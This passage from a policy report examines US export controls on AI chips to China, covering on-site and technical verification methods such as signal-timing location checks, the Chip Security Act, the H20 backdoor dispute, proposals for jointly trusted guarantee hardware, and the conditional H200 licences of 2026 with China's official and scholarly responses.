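The Unverified List is public, so Beijing can check whether BIS keeps its commitment to remove companies it has verified. BIS did so in December 2022 and August 2023. The commitment is small, though, because the companies removed in August 2023 were mostly in fields such as solar power, machinery and chemistry, and an American government seeking dominance in AI could have removed them just as easily. Removal also leaves every other licence requirement in place.

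It is also doubtful that the visits reassure the American side, as they are supposed to. In December 2023, after more than a year of renewed checks, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023) found no reason to trust Chinese assurances and urged officials to assume that China would divert any militarily useful item to its armed forces. An officer who finds every machine in its place cannot refute that assumption, because it concerns what the Chinese state might do later.

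China now has the legal means to ask for visits of its own. The State Council's regulation lets the Commerce Ministry verify foreign users of controlled Chinese goods and put those who refuse on a watch list. Covington's *China Promulgates New Dual-Use Export Control Regulations* (2024) compares this list to the American Unverified List. A foreign company that cooperates can come off the list. The regulation also calls for cooperation with other countries on the principle of equality and reciprocity.

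If Washington let Chinese officers visit American factories that use controlled Chinese minerals, the arrangement would come closer to passing the third test, and each government would have a reason to treat the other's inspectors decently. But China would learn nothing about the American AI programme it fears unless its officers could also visit American data centres.

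## Checking chips by technical means

BIS could not keep track of AI chips bought in large numbers through end-use visits, so it would need cheaper checks that it could repeat often. Researchers have proposed several, some of which rely on the chip itself. So far, engineers have made more progress in developing these checks than governments have in accepting them.

### Location, user and use

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts checks that could start within about a year into three categories. End-location verification checks whether a chip is still in the country or building where the licence allows it. End-user verification identifies who is really buying or renting the chips. End-use verification checks whether anyone is using them for a forbidden purpose.

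| Method | Category | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Location | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Location | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Location | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Random return requests | Location | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
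| Timing a signal to the chip | Location | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Stricter customer screening | User | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of customer screening | User | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Use | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of rented computing power | Use | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

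"High" means that state-linked buyers, companies hiding behind shell firms and brokers whose business is reselling chips would all find a method hard to evade. "Low" means that a moderately resourced opponent could defeat it alone. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test the methods. Three of the location checks rate high, but neither of the use checks does. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to exchange chips for promises, because a Chinese promise would mostly be about how the chips are used.

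An on-site inspector compares the serial numbers on the machines with a list of the chips that should be there. BIS often has no such list, because its records show what exporters have shipped and its general rules do not require companies to log what they currently hold. Prosecutors allege that smugglers have deceived inspectors on site. Video is cheaper but easier to fake, so an auditor might tell an employee with a camera, without warning, which rack to open next.

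Under a random return request, BIS would name a few chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to the nearest American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Suppose an operator has 1,000 H200s and has secretly sent 100 of them elsewhere. If BIS asks for 20, the chance that at least one of them is missing is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If BIS asks for only four, the chance falls to 34%. Avellar and Grunewald expect returns to add only a small fraction to the swaps that data centres already make for repairs. At one American supercomputing centre, those swaps came to about 0.45% of the chips a year. A programme that requested so few chips would usually miss a diversion of this size in any one year, so the "high" rating seems to depend on larger requests. In China, companies would presumably also need the Commerce Ministry's consent, as they do for any foreign inspection.

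To check the user, an exporter collects the customer's ownership records, addresses and directors' names, and screens them against the American lists of restricted parties. This can expose a shell company before the sale, but it doesn't show what happens afterwards.

The simplest check on use is to compare a customer's declared purpose with its ordinary business. A biology laboratory that wants an unusually large amount of computing power might deserve a second look, although a front company with a plausible business would pass. A cloud provider can also be audited more precisely, using its billing records and this formula:

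Total operations = peak speed × utilisation × seconds of use × number of chips

If the hospital group from Chengdu rents its 200 H200s in Malaysia for 30 days and keeps them half busy, the total is:

989.5 × 10¹² × 0.5 × 2,592,000 × 200 ≈ 2.6 × 10²³ operations

That is 144,000 chip-hours, about a twentieth of what DeepSeek reported for the final training run of V3. An auditor could conclude that the group did not train a large model on those machines, but would still not know whether it used them to analyse tumour scans or radar images.

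Such an audit would still supplement the remote-access rule of November 2026, which limits how much computing power Chinese customers can use at one time but not for how long. A customer that kept 757 H200s running for a year would use 6.6 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as the V3 run used, without crossing the threshold. Customers could spread their work over several providers, so the providers would have to share information.

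### Timing a signal to a chip

American lawmakers and chip companies have argued most about the timing check. It relies on the speed of light in glass fibre, about 200 km per millisecond.

1. The manufacturer stores a unique secret key in each chip.
2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
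4. The server stops the clock, checks the signature and converts the time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signature shows that the right chip answered, not another machine closer to the server.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore, the chip should be in a data centre in Johor, just across the Malaysian border, and the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds. The signal travelled both ways, so each leg took at most 2 milliseconds:

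2 ms × 200 km per ms = 400 km

The chip is therefore within 400 km of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. The chip is probably much nearer than 400 km, since cables bend and the chip needs time to sign the number. Those delays can make the circle too large but never too small. (A very cautious inspector would allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, and use 600 km. That still rules out Hainan.)

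A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one could result from distance, a congested network or a deliberate delay, and the server's timing can't distinguish between them. Inspectors would therefore have to treat a slow or missing reply as a reason to investigate. Avellar and Grunewald add that unusually fast private lines could mislead a system that infers distance from ordinary internet speeds, and that anyone who took control of a landmark could falsify its measurements.

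How much a reply proves also depends on where the landmark is. The area within 400 km of Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so the reply does not show which country the chip is in. A reply to a landmark in Hanoi would have to arrive within about 1.3 milliseconds, not 4, to rule out China, whose border is less than 150 km away. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want dense networks of landmarks near places where smuggling is likely. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for Nvidia.

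A chip must be running to be timed, so the check misses diversion during shipping and storage. It also doesn't show what a chip is used for. A chip in Johor returns the same signature whether it is recommending products, training a chatbot for a company in Shanghai or analysing satellite images for an army. Much of the activity that worried Washington when it wrote the remote-access rule happens on chips that are where their licences say they should be.

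### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Congress has come close to making such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require security mechanisms on exported AI chips to reveal illegal diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on December 8, 2026. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) lists the act among three export control bills in the House's final version of the defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week.

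The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) says the mechanisms could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, so the act would not necessarily require tracking. It expects the work to take ten more staff at BIS and $12 million through 2031. Under the March text, the Commerce Department would choose among the options and have a year to put them into effect. It would then have another year to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more years to require them, so some might not arrive until about 2030.

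The blogger Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March text calls for "periodic" audits, which an operator could prepare for, and lets the department choose whether to keep a record of where each chip belongs. She writes as a layperson, but her second point is good, because a timed reply from Johor is of little use to an official who does not know whether the chip is supposed to be there.

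The industry's ability to comply is less disputed than it looks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who cosponsored the bill, who recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

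Nvidia's monitoring software suggests that Foster is right. The company announced the software, which is for data centres, in December 2025. It can estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that it is about as accurate as looking up a computer's internet address, which usually identifies the country and sometimes the city. Independent developers had earlier built a rough prototype for the H100. Customers choose whether to install Nvidia's software, and smugglers presumably would not, so it can help honest operators show where their chips are but will catch few dishonest ones.

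The act's supporters see it as a way to deny chips to China. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast says that "we need confidence" that the chips do not reach the Chinese military. He wants this confidence for the United States, and says that "This is about winning the AI Arms Race." An early text of the bill, from the House Select Committee on China, suggested that better checks could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments, but for partner countries. When lawmakers moved the three bills into the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

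### The H20 backdoor dispute

China had already objected to location tracking a year earlier. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that Washington would license the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company over what it called "serious security issues" with its chips. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that the chips could track their location and be shut down remotely, an accusation reproduced on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog (Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

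Nvidia denied it, and repeated the denial when it announced its monitoring software that December, saying that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". A kill switch would let somebody disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way into a system.

The regulator probably had American politicians in mind. That spring, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* described Foster's plan for a law that would track exported chips and stop them from starting up if their owners lacked a proper licence. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. This doesn't contradict Nvidia's denial, because a chip with a secret key can answer a timed challenge only once somebody writes the software and sets up the servers, and the chip's capability doesn't show that anyone was tracking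 H20s. No public evidence shows that the H20 contains a working backdoor, and the accusation also suited a government that wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

Even so, a Chinese official who fully believed Nvidia's denial would have reasons to worry. Location replies from all the American chips in China would reveal where its data centres are and how many machines each one holds. Washington could use that information in a trade dispute or, in the worst case, to choose targets. The software that answers location requests also needs updates, and an update could add functions the buyer never agreed to. Any power to switch off unlicensed chips would matter most in a crisis, when Washington could withdraw the licences.

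Avellar and Grunewald rate the timing check "not invasive" because the inspector needs no access to the building or to business secrets. That standard makes sense for a data-centre manager, but the H20 dispute was about a foreign power having any connection to the chip. By that standard, a visiting inspector might be less intrusive than the timing check, because the host government can watch the inspector and see them leave.

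CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft of the Chip Security Act avoided any suggestion of a mandatory kill switch, barred features that would weaken cybersecurity, and put off more invasive measures until after a study. These limits should offer China some reassurance, but they depend on an American law that Congress can amend, and a Chinese engineer cannot confirm them by examining a chip. Tracking chips, like denying them, is also a poor signal of good intentions, because a United States that wanted dominance would want tracking at least as much.

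American officials reason similarly about Chinese goods. A 2025 regulation keeps most Chinese cars off the American market because drivers' data might reach China. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defence bill requiring checks on exported chips would, if passed, also write the ban on Chinese vehicles into law until at least 2042.

### Checks that both governments could trust

A location check that Nvidia runs and BIS relies on serves only the US government. To reassure both governments, a system would have to let each examine how it works, and its results would have to cover American chips as well as Chinese ones. Nvidia has taken a small step towards openness by releasing the agent for its monitoring service as open source, which it says is meant to let others audit it. Chinese engineers can read that code, but they cannot see the design of the chip it runs on.

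*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, describes a more ambitious version called FlexHEG. It would add a separate "guarantee processor" to each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor would produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done and would do, for instance that it had not taken part in a training run beyond an agreed size. Because these claims cover much more than the chip's location, the design has to be very hard to subvert.

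Both governments would need to be able to inspect the design. They could review an existing one, but a review may miss a deliberately planted flaw. Researchers have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening an American encryption standard in that way. Alternatively, the governments could design the parts together and justify every choice to each other. Aarne and Petrie think software and chip logic are suited to review after they are designed, while the enclosure probably needs a joint design, because physical protection is much harder to prove correct.

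If the two sides cannot work together even that far, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every output would pass through both, and the device would lock if they disagreed, so a backdoor in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. Doubling the parts might raise the cost of the protection from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Each side could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want enclosures that its rival cannot open. This would not work for the guarantee processor, because a flaw in the part that issues licences could let one side restrict the other's chips, which is the fear behind the H20 dispute.

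A trustworthy design is worth little if someone can alter the devices in the factory. The proposal therefore has both sides keep joint custody of production, with staff from each bloc on site, tamper-evident packaging and random assignment of chips to testing laboratories. Inspectors would also take perhaps one finished device in a thousand and examine it down to its circuits. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be:

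1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Sampling would have a 95% chance of detecting tampering if 3,000 devices were altered, and a chance of under 10% if 100 were. It would make large-scale cheating hard, but Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

The checks must also protect secrets, because no developer will show its model to a rival's inspectors. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips store fingerprints of a model at intervals during training. These are short codes computed from the model that cannot be used to reconstruct it. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and they would repeat small parts of it in a facility that both sides trust to see whether the fingerprints match. This could establish how large a run was without the model leaving that facility. It would not show whether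 a general-purpose model is civilian or military, so an agreement would do better to limit something measurable, such as the size of training runs.

Finally, the checks have to cover both sides' chips. The Chip Security Act applies to American exports, so it gives Beijing no information about the data centres in Virginia and Tennessee that it has most reason to fear. It would not cover Huawei's chips either. In a 2025 overview of how states could verify agreements on AI, Mauricio Baker and colleagues suggest separate monitoring devices that inspectors could attach to chips from outside, as well as features built into the chips and human sources such as whistleblowers. Attached devices look more promising for Huawei's chips, since nobody would have to redesign them, though much of the technology does not exist yet.

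Older chips without a guarantee processor would go on a register. That would be awkward for both governments because smugglers brought in many of China's chips. Beijing would have to declare those chips, and Washington would have to refrain from punishing the companies that hold them.

| Check | Status in December 2026 | Chips covered | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection and customer screening | In use | American exports | BIS and exporters |
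| Nvidia's location software | Available, optional | Nvidia chips whose owners install it | The owner and Nvidia |
| Chip Security Act mechanisms | In the negotiated defence bill | American exports | BIS |
| Random return requests | Proposed | American exports | BIS |
| FlexHEG with paired processors | Proposed | Both sides' | Both sides |

Only FlexHEG would let Chinese officials confirm anything about American AI, but it is the furthest from being built. It would need engineering work and an organization to run it, such as the international agency that several proposals describe.

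Avellar and Grunewald hope that the checks built for export controls will serve as a trial for such agreements. This is technically plausible, since timing a signal works the same way whoever runs the server. But if Chinese companies first meet location checks as an American condition, in a law whose sponsors talk about winning an arms race, their government may be slower to accept the same technology later in a treaty. A small joint trial, with a few hundred chips in each country and landmarks controlled by both governments, would better test whether Beijing objects to the technology or to who controls it.

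## Selling chips on conditions: the H200 licences of 2026

Engineers may need years to build checks that Washington and Beijing could both trust. In January 2026 the United States tried something simpler and offered to let China buy the H200, a powerful AI chip, on conditions. This approach, called conditional access, permits the sale of a controlled item if the seller and buyer meet stated requirements. A Chinese company gains nothing by behaving well if sales are denied regardless, but it might gain something under conditional access.

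### The terms of the January rule

The chip was Nvidia's H200, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in its rule of January 15, 2026.

The rule sets two performance ceilings, 21,000 for total processing performance (TPP) and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. The H200 reaches about three-quarters of each, while Nvidia's newer B300 is far above the TPP ceiling. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia cannot design a new one to fit just under the ceilings, as it did with the H20.

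BIS also capped the quantity. The total TPP of a chip model exported to China and Macau cannot exceed half the total TPP of that model shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from the model's launch. Suppose that American customers have received a million H200s:

1,000,000 × 15,832 = 15.832 billion

15.832 billion × 0.5 ÷ 15,832 = 500,000

China could therefore buy 500,000, or a third of the two countries' combined total. For China to buy the three million H200s that CFR imagined for 2026, American customers would have to buy six million. The cap also stops rising once American customers switch to newer chips.

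The exporter must then certify that it will not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay any existing or new American order for its advanced chips, and that the sale will not take factory capacity away from chips for American users. A Chinese company with a licence could therefore lose its place to an American company that ordered later.

Several conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and describe how the buyer secures its building and screens its customers. The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. For a Chinese cloud company, that list would include its domestic customers who use the chips.

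A buyer that rents out computing power must also agree not to give the weights of models trained on the chips to any end user unknown to BIS, unless BIS consents. Ordinary end-use controls on chips do not cover model weights in this way. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download, so the condition, read literally, could stop it from releasing one trained on H200s.

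Samples from each shipment must be tested in a laboratory in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan enter the country and incur a 25% tariff. The rate matches the government's share of revenue that President Trump announced in December 2025. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that a tariff may have been a way to collect the money without breaking the export control law, which forbids fees for licence applications.

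The proclamation behind the tariff, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), exempts chips for American data centres, research and most other domestic uses. It also rules out drawback, the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods, so in practice the tariff works much like an export tax. Its legal basis is a finding that chip imports threaten national security, which is an odd reason to tax chips that are imported only to be re-exported.

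### What a Chinese official could infer

| Condition | Main purpose | Who can satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance ceilings | Protect the American lead | The chip designer |
| 50% cap | Protect the American lead | Nvidia, by selling more at home |
| Proof of American supply | Protect the American lead | Nvidia and its factories |
| No military use or users | Prevent military use | The Chinese buyer |
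| Customer checks and list of remote users | Prevent military use | The Chinese buyer |
| Limits on passing on model weights | Prevent military use | The Chinese buyer |
| American laboratory test | Enforce the ceilings and bring in the chips | The laboratory |
| 25% tariff | Raise revenue | The importer |

The purposes in the table are partly a matter of judgement. The supply condition, for example, also protects American customers from shortages. But an official in Beijing would probably notice from the last column that a Chinese company can meet the military conditions through its own conduct but can do nothing about those that protect the American lead.

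The military conditions are the most reassuring, because they signal that Washington will sell to a civilian company that does not let the military use its machines. They also require the company to give a foreign government its customer list, and BIS says it will check the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate". This disclosure requirement is new, but the prohibitions were mostly in force already.

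The ceilings could mean either a return to earlier policy or a gradual tightening. Before 2022 Washington was content to stay a couple of generations ahead, and selling the H200 while keeping back newer chips looks like the same approach, which a Chinese official might find mildly encouraging. But BIS did not say that it would raise the ceilings as technology improves, and if they stay fixed, they will allow China a little less each year relative to the frontier.

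The 50% cap is harder to interpret kindly. A limit meant to keep chips from the Chinese armed forces would not need to depend on how many H200s Americans buy. BIS justifies the cap by saying that China's computing capabilities should "not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", and the rule cites the need to maintain American technological superiority. Like Sullivan's 2022 speech, this wording would feed the suspicion that Washington wants a permanent lead.

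The laboratory test might also make a Chinese official worry about tampering, because every H200 now had to pass through the United States on its way to China. Five months before the rule, China's internet regulator had accused Nvidia of selling chips with hidden functions. Although the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the tests would verify "performance and security", the rule lists only performance measures such as speed and memory. A Chinese laboratory could repeat those measurements after delivery, but it could not easily show that nobody had altered the chip.

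The tariff is a poor measure of hostility, because a government that takes a quarter of the price has some reason to want the sales to continue. The rate had risen quickly, however. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from weaker chips, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.

### What happened to the licensed chips

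Beijing told Chinese technology companies in September 2025 to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips. In January 2026 it cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s, but had not settled the conditions. Becher reports that these might include buying Chinese chips as well. Nvidia demanded full payment in advance, at up to $30,000 a chip, in case either government changed its mind. In March Nvidia said it had orders and was restarting production.

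Around the Beijing summit of May 2026, news emerged that the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. In mid-July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that Washington was licensing more buyers but deliveries were still negligible.

That month Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says approvals could total fewer than 200,000, under half of January's figure. Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference.

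The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, a higher figure than in other reports, and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious place to put those chips, but it lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

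On September 19, Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that Chinese customs was still blocking the H200s. Some were getting through, though. Nvidia later disclosed sales of $2.4 billion in licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At $30,000 each:

$2.4 billion ÷ $30,000 = 80,000 chips

Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each by early November, so the two figures are roughly consistent. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so 80,000 of them would match the computing power of Huawei's entire Horinger site.

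AsiaOne cites two people familiar with the matter who said that a much larger number of H200s, about 600,000, were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. That is four-fifths of the 750,000 that ten companies could buy at 75,000 each. Together, the chips would have about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output. At the same price, the stockpile would be worth $18 billion, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of it as sales or the estimate is too high.

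On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said only that "national security dynamics" were changing its market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

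Beijing's import limits could explain the halt, because Nvidia had little to gain from shipping more chips to a full warehouse, but so could American politics. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) describes closer scrutiny of the company's Chinese sales after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid allegations about a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. In early December 2026 the January rule was still in place, but Nvidia had no plans to use it.

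### Why Beijing held back

Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. A tariff of at most $7,500 on a $30,000 chip can hardly have deterred buyers willing to pay that much. The obstacle was the Chinese government, which has not fully explained its reasons.

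Distrust is one possible reason. Beijing may fear hidden functions in the chips, as it said about the H20, or it may fear that Washington will cut off the supply. The July guidance fits the second fear better, because a government that seriously suspected the hardware would be unlikely to let its leading companies train models on it. Limiting the number of chips, however, keeps companies from depending entirely on a supplier they could lose.

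Industrial policy explains the same guidance at least as well. Nvidia's advantage is greatest in training, and Chinese chips can more easily replace its products in inference, so Beijing allowed imports for training, where it needed them, and reserved the inference market for Chinese firms. Beijing had reason to worry about that market because David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had defended the earlier sales of weaker chips as a way to deprive Huawei of "this giant market share".

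The problem with this explanation is that Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand, so blocking H200 imports does not increase sales of its Ascend chips today. The benefit would come later, if Chinese developers get used to writing software for Chinese chips.

Beijing may also have used the chips for bargaining. Customs officials can quickly admit or block shipments, and the first deliveries came about a month before President Xi's visit to Washington in September. But the American trade representative said that chip controls did not come up at the May summit. Beijing also seems to have little to gain from threatening to refuse chips that its own companies need, beyond costing Nvidia sales and the US Treasury some tariff revenue.

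The American conditions are the remaining possible explanation for Beijing's reluctance. Chinese officials had good reason to dislike them, particularly the customer lists and the limits on model weights. But Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H20, which came without this set of certifications. The conditions probably added a little to its reluctance, while the main causes were fear of dependence and the wish to build a Chinese industry.

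### The January rule and the four tests

China took no part in writing the procedures, but it had a veto because each chip needed a Chinese import approval as well as an American licence. It used that veto freely. Each government decided separately whether to allow a sale, so the two had not agreed on how to run the trade.

China can learn a lot about American intentions from the rule, including some things that would alarm it. It can also infer a little about American computing power from the cap, since 600,000 H200s exported legally to China, which for BIS includes Hong Kong, would imply at least 1.2 million delivered in the United States. But the certifications and the laboratory's results go to BIS, so China cannot confirm how many H200s American customers received or whether BIS treated similar applications alike.

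The rule fails the last test outright because it places no obligation on the issuer. An exporter that meets every condition gets only a case-by-case review. BIS can also revoke a laboratory's approval "at any time and for any reason", which suspends case-by-case review for the exporters that use that laboratory until they find another. The United States could have issued this rule without giving up anything important even if it wanted lasting dominance, so Beijing had little reason to change its mind about American motives.

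### A commercial bargain

It may be unfair to apply these tests to the H200 policy, because it may never have been meant to build confidence. President Trump said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, and it followed months of lobbying by Huang. On this view, the H200 sales were a commercial bargain from the start, with some security conditions attached to make them acceptable in Washington.

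Defenders of conditional access can reply that predictable rules matter more than the motives behind them. If a Chinese company knows which chips it may buy and what it has to do to get them, it and its government have less reason to expect a sudden cut-off. A commercial motive might even help, because Beijing can believe in it more easily than in American goodwill.

This is a good argument for a predictable trade, but the trade in H200s was not predictable. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Washington blocked the H20, allowed it again for a share of the revenue, and then opened sales of the far stronger H200 for a larger share. In November 2026, BIS restricted the renting of chips abroad, a day or two before Nvidia announced its halt. China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions departed from the consensus between the two countries' leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly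 opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Beijing was no more consistent. It banned purchases, approved 400,000 chips, and then left most of them at the border.

Washington could have made the offer more reassuring without selling more chips. It could have promised to approve any application that met the conditions, to keep those conditions fixed for several years and to give notice before changing them. These promises would have limited its freedom to cut China off, so a hostile government would be reluctant to make them. They would also have removed one of Beijing's better reasons for keeping the chips out. A Chinese official who warned in July against depending on American supply could point out in November that the supply had lasted less than three months.

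## How China has received the controls and answered them

China has kept out most of the H200s, its ministries protest against each major new American chip control, and since 2020 it has built up export controls that closely resemble the American ones. A control can build confidence only if Chinese officials see it as something better than a plain denial of chips, and their words and conduct are the best evidence of how they see it.

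### The official position

In December 2021, before the chip rules existed, China's State Council set out its general view of export controls in a white paper, *China's Export Controls*. The council accepted that states may restrict dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to stop weapons from spreading, but it objected to states that abuse such restrictions, discriminate between buyers or apply double standards.

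Five days earlier, the UN General Assembly had adopted a resolution that China sponsored on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. Of the Assembly's 193 members, 78 voted for it, 53 voted against and 32 abstained. The resolution expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries for peaceful purposes and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The United States and most of its allies voted against it, arguing that it would weaken existing arrangements against the spread of weapons.

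The resolution bears on the first test for a confidence-building measure, whether the target has accepted how it works. China was proposing a forum where countries affected by controls would have a say. But the resolution is not binding, and it gives sellers no way to check that a buyer's use is peaceful, which is what worries Washington. In December 2022, two months after the first chip rule, China also brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization. The United States replied that the organization could not judge national security questions.

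China's Commerce and Foreign Ministries responded to the remote-access rule on November 17, 2026, the day after BIS released it. According to Global Times, the Commerce Ministry said that Washington had "generalized the concept of national security" and interfered in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun also accused the United States of "long-arm jurisdiction", the usual Chinese term for applying American law abroad.

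As state media reported them, both statements treat the rule as an attack on trade and development. Neither addresses the American claim that the chips help China's armed forces, or promises anything about how Chinese companies will use them. This complicates any attempt to turn chip controls into a confidence-building measure, because an American assurance about military motives would answer a complaint that Beijing did not make that day.

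### What Chinese scholars say

Chinese scholars have been more specific than the ministries. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) examines a draft BIS rule, withdrawn that March, that would have tied the scrutiny of buyers worldwide to the number of chips they wanted. The press reported three tiers:

- Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced the lightest checks.
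- Above that, they would have needed prior approval and might have had to disclose their data centre's purpose, its customers and even the architecture of their models.
- For more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI.

The Fudan analysis calls the disclosure in the middle tier "a largely one-way transparency requirement". It says that American inspections of foreign data centres would challenge the host country's judicial sovereignty, and warns that the data centres would come to resemble American "enclaves". The third test raises the same objection, since only one side would be able to confirm anything. The analysis also treats limits on the performance and number of chips as a cheaper way to compete than a complete ban, because they could hold rivals "in a long-term follower position".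 So at least some Chinese analysts read the H200 rule as an attempt to prolong the American lead.

Other scholars have drawn different lessons. Wei Shaojun, a chip expert at Tsinghua University, urged Asian countries in September 2025 to stop relying on Nvidia's processors for AI, which suggests he sees the controls mainly as a reason to build a separate industry. In January 2022, before the chip rules, an institute at Peking University under the political scientist Wang Jisi concluded that technological decoupling would hurt both countries, and China more. The report soon disappeared from the web, so published views probably span a narrower range than scholars' actual views.

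Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, takes a more cooperative view. After Chinese and American experts discussed military AI in unofficial talks, she and the retired American general John Allen wrote an article in 2020 calling on the two countries to reduce its risks together.

In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute linked to the Commerce Ministry, says that China's own controls protect national security and help prevent greater international instability. This sounds much like the American case for denying China chips, and neither government seems to find the argument reassuring when the other makes it.

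### The five countries in between

Guo accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries. Malaysia's response is the clearest among the five countries that the November rule singles out, and it has largely gone along with the rule.

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that operators should comply with the US rules. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that his ministry also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and the limits on serving third parties.

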